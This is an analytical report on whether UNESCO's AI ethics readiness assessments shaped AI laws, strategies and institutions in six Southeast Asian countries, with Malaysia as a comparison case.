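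Viet Nam's earlier rank of 134th in the world for AI publications seems to be wrong. UNESCO's press release said the country had risen from 134th to 26th, and Truong repeats this, dating the lower rank to a decade earlier. But Ngo gives 134 as the number of AI papers that Vietnamese researchers published in 2010, followed by over 520 a year by 2017–2018. Thairath's *Vietnams Ambition to Become the Asia-Pacific AI Expertise Hub* gives the same numbers as Ngo.

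The figure of 134 is almost certainly a count of papers rather than a world rank. Ngo describes the increase to 520 papers as nearly fourfold, which fits a starting point of 134. The article also ranks Viet Nam fifth in ASEAN for 1996 to 2018, so it is unlikely to have been 134th in the world. Ngo's article is a machine translation and Thairath may have drawn on the same material, so this isn't quite independent confirmation. But a translation error is unlikely to produce numbers that fit together so well. Someone preparing a summary most likely mistook the number of papers for a rank.

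Viet Nam's 26th place in 2022 is still valid, but the climb of 108 places should not be used as evidence of progress. The number of papers published each year rose roughly thirtyfold between 2010 and 2023, which is better evidence, though only of growth in the volume of research.

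## What did governments do afterwards, and how much of it came from the reports?

All six governments have done or promised something that matches UNESCO's recommendations, but most of that work began before the reports came out. The Lao government gave its report the clearest public credit. None of the six appears to have adopted a law or strategy that cites its country report.

| Country | Main recommendations | What the government has done | Link to the report |
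|---|---|---|---|
| Lao PDR | Clearer legal mechanisms for AI | Promised in January 2026 that the findings would guide its AI strategy | Stated by the government |
| Philippines | – | Planned to invest over 9.9 billion pesos in AI projects | Announced at the report's handover, builds on earlier funding |
| Indonesia | A national AI agency | Drafted regulations on AI ethics and a roadmap, not issued by 30 October 2026 | Both follow earlier plans |
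| Cambodia | Finish the AI strategy, pass the data protection law and extend it to government | Strategy still a draft in June 2026, law not passed by mid-February 2026 | Both began before the assessment |
| Viet Nam | Revise laws on AI, create a national AI ethics committee | Prepared an AI law for the end of 2025 | Law already planned when the report came out |
| Thailand | An AI governance centre, a risk assessment framework | Announced a governance centre in June 2025 | Same month as the report |

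A dash means unknown.

### Promises at the launch events

On 27 January 2026, the day of the Lao launch, the government announced that the RAM's findings would guide its coming AI strategy, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). The technology minister, Santisouk Simmalavong, said the assessment would help the country develop AI that reflects national values and narrows the digital divide.

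This is the strongest statement of influence from any of the six governments, and it is plausible because the strategy was still unfinished. But the minister made it at a launch event, where he was unlikely to say he would ignore the report. The strategy itself would be better evidence, especially if it includes the rules on algorithmic transparency and redress that UNESCO found missing.

The Philippine government was more cautious. The Department of Science and Technology (DOST) received the report in November 2025 and wrote that the findings "can complement and support" the new national AI strategy (DOST, 2025). At the same event, its secretary, Renato Solidum, said the department was looking to invest over 9.9 billion pesos in AI projects in areas such as health, farming, disaster management and data centres.

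The investment plan can't be a response to the finished report, since Solidum announced it at the handover. It also extends a programme under which DOST financed more than 100 AI research and training projects between 2018 and 2024. The assessment may still have had some effect before the report was finished. DOST dates the first consultations to November 2023, six months before UNESCO advertised for a lead expert, so officials had two years to hear the findings as they emerged. The most direct follow-up is a smaller plan by DOST and UNESCO to work next on the Ethical Impact Assessment.

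### Indonesia's delayed regulations

Indonesia has had the most time to respond. Its assessment produced a proposal for a national AI agency, which the government does not appear to have created. The communications ministry has worked instead on two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one containing a national roadmap.

Both build on work that predates the RAM. The roadmap implements the national AI strategy for 2020 to 2045, according to the OECD's entry on the *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), and the government had already issued a smaller ethics guideline in 2023. The assessment could still have shaped the drafts, because the same ministry led both. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister who presented the findings in Bangkok, has also spoken for the government on the roadmap. But *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (Antara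 News, 2026), which reports his explanation of the roadmap in September 2026, links it to two national development visions and does not mention UNESCO.

The government first planned to issue its AI rules in 2025, then moved the date to early 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). A draft of the ethics regulation from 27 January 2026 would apply to data providers and to businesses that develop, supply or operate AI systems, Mondaq (2026) reported. By late July the regulations had passed review by other ministries and needed only the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). Yet three months later the government was still "formulating" them, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). The roadmap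 has already lost a year because of the delay. The white paper covered 2025 to 2029, while the current draft starts in 2026, though Nezar still calls it a five-year plan.

An AI law is further off. On 17 November 2026 a parliamentary commission asked for an AI bill to be put on the 2027 legislative programme, according to *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026). The chair of parliament's legislation body replied that the bill would first need an academic paper, the background study that accompanies Indonesian bills, and would otherwise go on the medium-term list.

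Economic aims seem to have influenced the drafts at least as much as UNESCO did. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) quotes the roadmap's goal of "economic growth", especially through using AI in the president's priority programmes, which include a free-meal scheme worth $15 billion. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reports that the ministry also wanted the rules to attract investment in talent and infrastructure.

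Torres, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that good AI governance would help Indonesia join the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and keep foreign investors interested. The Chamber is a business lobby group with an interest in light rules. Still, UNESCO can't offer OECD membership or foreign money, and Nezar himself worried in October that regulation might become "overly burdensome".

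### Cambodia's two drafts

Cambodia's report has a long list of recommendations, but the two most important concern documents that the government was already writing.

UNESCO recommended that Cambodia finish its national AI strategy in 2025 or 2026, with indicators for each goal and a public dashboard to show progress. It also recommended a dedicated team to carry out the strategy and a permanent advisory body with members from government, business, universities and civil society.

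The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Announcement on the Progress of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the government has since opened a public consultation on the draft. In February 2026 the head of the digital academy CADT was still presenting a draft abroad, according to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *H.E. Seng Sopheap Participates in the World Governments Summit in Dubai* (2026). The OECD's entry on the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) still listed the strategy as a draft on 9 June, more than a year into the period it covers.

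Cambodia's strategy was already in preparation when UNESCO and the government used the RAM to support it, according to both forewords to the Cambodian report, so UNESCO can't take credit for its existence. The report could still have influenced its content. One of the six priorities in the consultation draft, the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications' *National AI Strategy*, is ethical and responsible AI, and UNESCO appears in the draft's list of abbreviations. This shows that the drafters had UNESCO in mind, but not that they changed anything because of the report.

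The plan for a data protection law is older still. The ministry announced in February 2021 that it would prepare one, more than three years before the assessment began, and Cambodia had not enacted it by mid-February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Cambodia* (2026). Passing the law would therefore, on its own, be weak evidence of UNESCO's influence.

The final law's scope would be a better sign of the report's influence. The draft that UNESCO examined covered only private bodies, and UNESCO asked the government to protect people from misuse of their data by public bodies as well. Ministries have little reason to volunteer for such limits, so if the final law covers public bodies, that would be fairly good evidence that the report helped.

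In April 2026, within a year of UNESCO's report, Cambodia's industry and science ministry launched an AI governance report with UN-ESCAP, the UN's regional economic commission (MISTI (2026)). This gave Cambodia another framework for governing AI, from a different ministry and a different part of the UN. The two frameworks may well be compatible, and UNESCO had suggested working with UN-ESCAP. But this also looks a lot like the overlap between ministries that UNESCO had warned about.

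In July 2026 Cambodia became one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026). Joining is consistent with UNESCO's advice to take part in more international forums, but China's diplomacy is a much more likely explanation.

### Viet Nam's AI law

According to the table in Trịnh's article, Viet Nam's report makes 21 recommendations, 14 of them high priority and none low priority. They include revising the laws on AI and updating the national strategy by 2026, and creating a national AI ethics committee by 2027. The report also recommends public procurement rules that take ethics into account, with medium priority and a deadline of 2028.

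The government's biggest step was an AI law. *Vietnam's AI Push*, by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, described the law and a national AI ethics code as upcoming, with the law due by the end of 2025. The National Assembly appears to have passed the law that December, to take effect in March 2026.

UNESCO's report came out that October, too late to have prompted the bill, which must already have been well advanced. But officials at the science ministry, which led the assessment, would have known the main findings long before then and could have used them in drafting.

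Trịnh's article gives a reason to doubt that the assessment did much to shape Vietnam's AI law. The article, which the journal accepted in late January 2026, argues that the RAM was valuable for Vietnamese policy but doesn't mention the law. An official making that case would probably have used the law as an example if the assessment had clearly shaped it. This evidence is indirect, but it would take an official text that cites the report to outweigh it.

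### Thailand's governance centre

Thailand has the closest match between a recommendation and a government decision. UNESCO proposed a centre for AI governance and policy that would build on the expertise of the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA). The centre could later become a "Category 2" centre, an institute that the host country runs in association with UNESCO. In June 2025, the month the report came out, Thailand announced an AI Governance Practice Centre.

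The timing suggests that the government and UNESCO developed the idea together. Over 100 people, including officials, had discussed the draft recommendations at a workshop on 6 May, and ETDA was already the country's focal point for research on AI governance. The dates fit equally well whether the recommendation prompted the centre or the government wanted UNESCO's backing for a centre it already planned to build.

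ETDA also has a project to turn the 2021 Recommendation into a plan for Thailand. If this succeeds, UNESCO can fairly claim some influence, though at least as much of it would come from the Recommendation as from the country report.

The priorities in the Thai report suit the government fairly well. UNESCO gave high priority to data sharing, AI testing facilities and the new centre. It gave low priority, with a deadline of 2030, to a right to object to automated decisions and to guidelines on buying AI for the public sector. These two measures would most directly help people treated unfairly by an automated system. A proposed framework for assessing the risks of AI also got high priority, but it relies heavily on developers assessing their own systems.

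In at least one area, UNESCO recommended more than the Thai government had planned. It recommended raising spending on research and development to 2.5% of GDP by 2030, while the government's own target, according to the report, was 2%. If Thailand adopts the higher figure, the report will be one plausible reason.

A Thai AI act would be harder to credit to UNESCO, because UNESCO did not call for one in any of its four legal recommendations to the country. Parliament could use an act to create the risk framework, but it could also pass one for other reasons.

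Some changes in Thailand cover the same area as a UNESCO recommendation but do not carry it out. In January 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins noted a proposal to make government agencies choose cloud services from a preapproved list. The proposal concerns digital procurement, but it has no visible connection to UNESCO's recommendation to check AI purchases for their effects on human rights.

### Malaysia without a report

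Malaysia made similar moves without a published report. It issued national AI ethics guidelines in September 2024 and set up a National AI Office the same year. UNESCO had closed its call for a lead expert for the assessment only that July, so the assessment could hardly have produced either.

Indonesia completed its assessment that autumn. Two years later, it was still waiting for its ethics regulation and had no AI agency. When Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission, argued for an AI bill in November 2026, he said Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, neither of which has a report. UNESCO also used both countries as examples in its advice to Cambodia on regulatory sandboxes, in which new technology is tested under a regulator's supervision.

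A country therefore doesn't need a report to write AI guidelines or create a central office. But the comparison doesn't show that reports are useless. Malaysia has more money and more experienced institutions than Cambodia or Lao PDR, and a country with weaker institutions may gain more from outside help. Governments that need help are also more likely to ask for an assessment, which would make countries with reports look slow even if the reports had sped them up.

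Malaysia and its neighbours also had advice from ASEAN, which published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024, three months before Indonesia launched the region's first assessment. At the ASEAN AI summit in Malaysia in 2025, Cambodia's telecommunications minister said his country was ready to integrate regional AI governance, including through data protection laws and AI ethics policies (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Telecom Minister Shares Cambodia’s Priorities for AI Security* (2025)).

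ASEAN's influence is difficult to separate from UNESCO's, partly because UNESCO passes on ASEAN's advice. UNESCO's Cambodian report recommends ASEAN's guidelines as a model, along with the sectoral guidelines written by Thailand's ETDA. The European Union's influence is also difficult to separate from UNESCO's. Cambodia's drafters borrowed from EU data protection law, Indonesian legislators point to Europe as an example, and the EU paid for several of the assessments. A Cambodian guideline on AI ethics could therefore owe something to all three organisations, and the people who wrote it might not be able to say how much came from each.

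### A shared agenda or a record of existing plans?

Trịnh makes the fullest case that the RAM had an effect. More than 100 participants took part in Viet Nam, from ministries, universities, technology companies and civil society. According to the article, this helped officials see AI as a policy issue that also involves education, labour and welfare, rather than a purely technical matter. The RAM also showed them where responsibilities were unclear or rules overlapped.

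This is believable, because officials who have to answer the same questionnaire will probably learn something about each other's work, and poor coordination was one of the most common problems in the region. But Trịnh works for the ministry that led the assessment and gives no example of a decision that changed because of it. A change in how officials think is also very hard for an outsider to check.

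The other reading is that the reports mostly recorded what governments already intended to do. The dates support this, since Indonesia's strategy, Cambodia's data protection law and the Philippine funding programme all began years before UNESCO's reports. In Thailand and Cambodia, the stated purpose of the assessment was to support an existing or planned strategy. In Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Moves Up Government AI Readiness Index*, the Cambodian ministry lists the report among its own achievements, together with the draft strategy and the draft data law.

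The recommendations are also broad enough to match many government policies. Thailand's report makes 22 and Viet Nam's makes 21, and the reports for Thailand, Cambodia and Viet Nam all propose regulatory sandboxes and changes to public procurement. Almost any government with an active AI policy would carry out a few items from such a list by chance. A match is therefore weak evidence that the report influenced policy, unless the recommendation was unusual or went against what the government wanted.

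The second reading better explains most of the governments' visible actions, but it doesn't rule out a more modest influence. A ministry that already wants a data protection law may find it easier to persuade the finance ministry or parliament when a UN agency has recommended the same thing. The report could then bring the law forward by a year or improve a few clauses without being the reason for it. So far there is little sign of faster progress in Indonesia or Cambodia, where the main drafts were still unfinished a year or more after the reports.

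Trịnh warns that the RAM could become a one-off exercise and suggests that Viet Nam repeat it, or at least its core indicators, every three to five years. UNESCO recommends another assessment in Thailand after the current strategy ends in 2027. A second round would be much more informative if assessors asked the responsible officials what they did about each earlier recommendation and why, including the ones they dropped.
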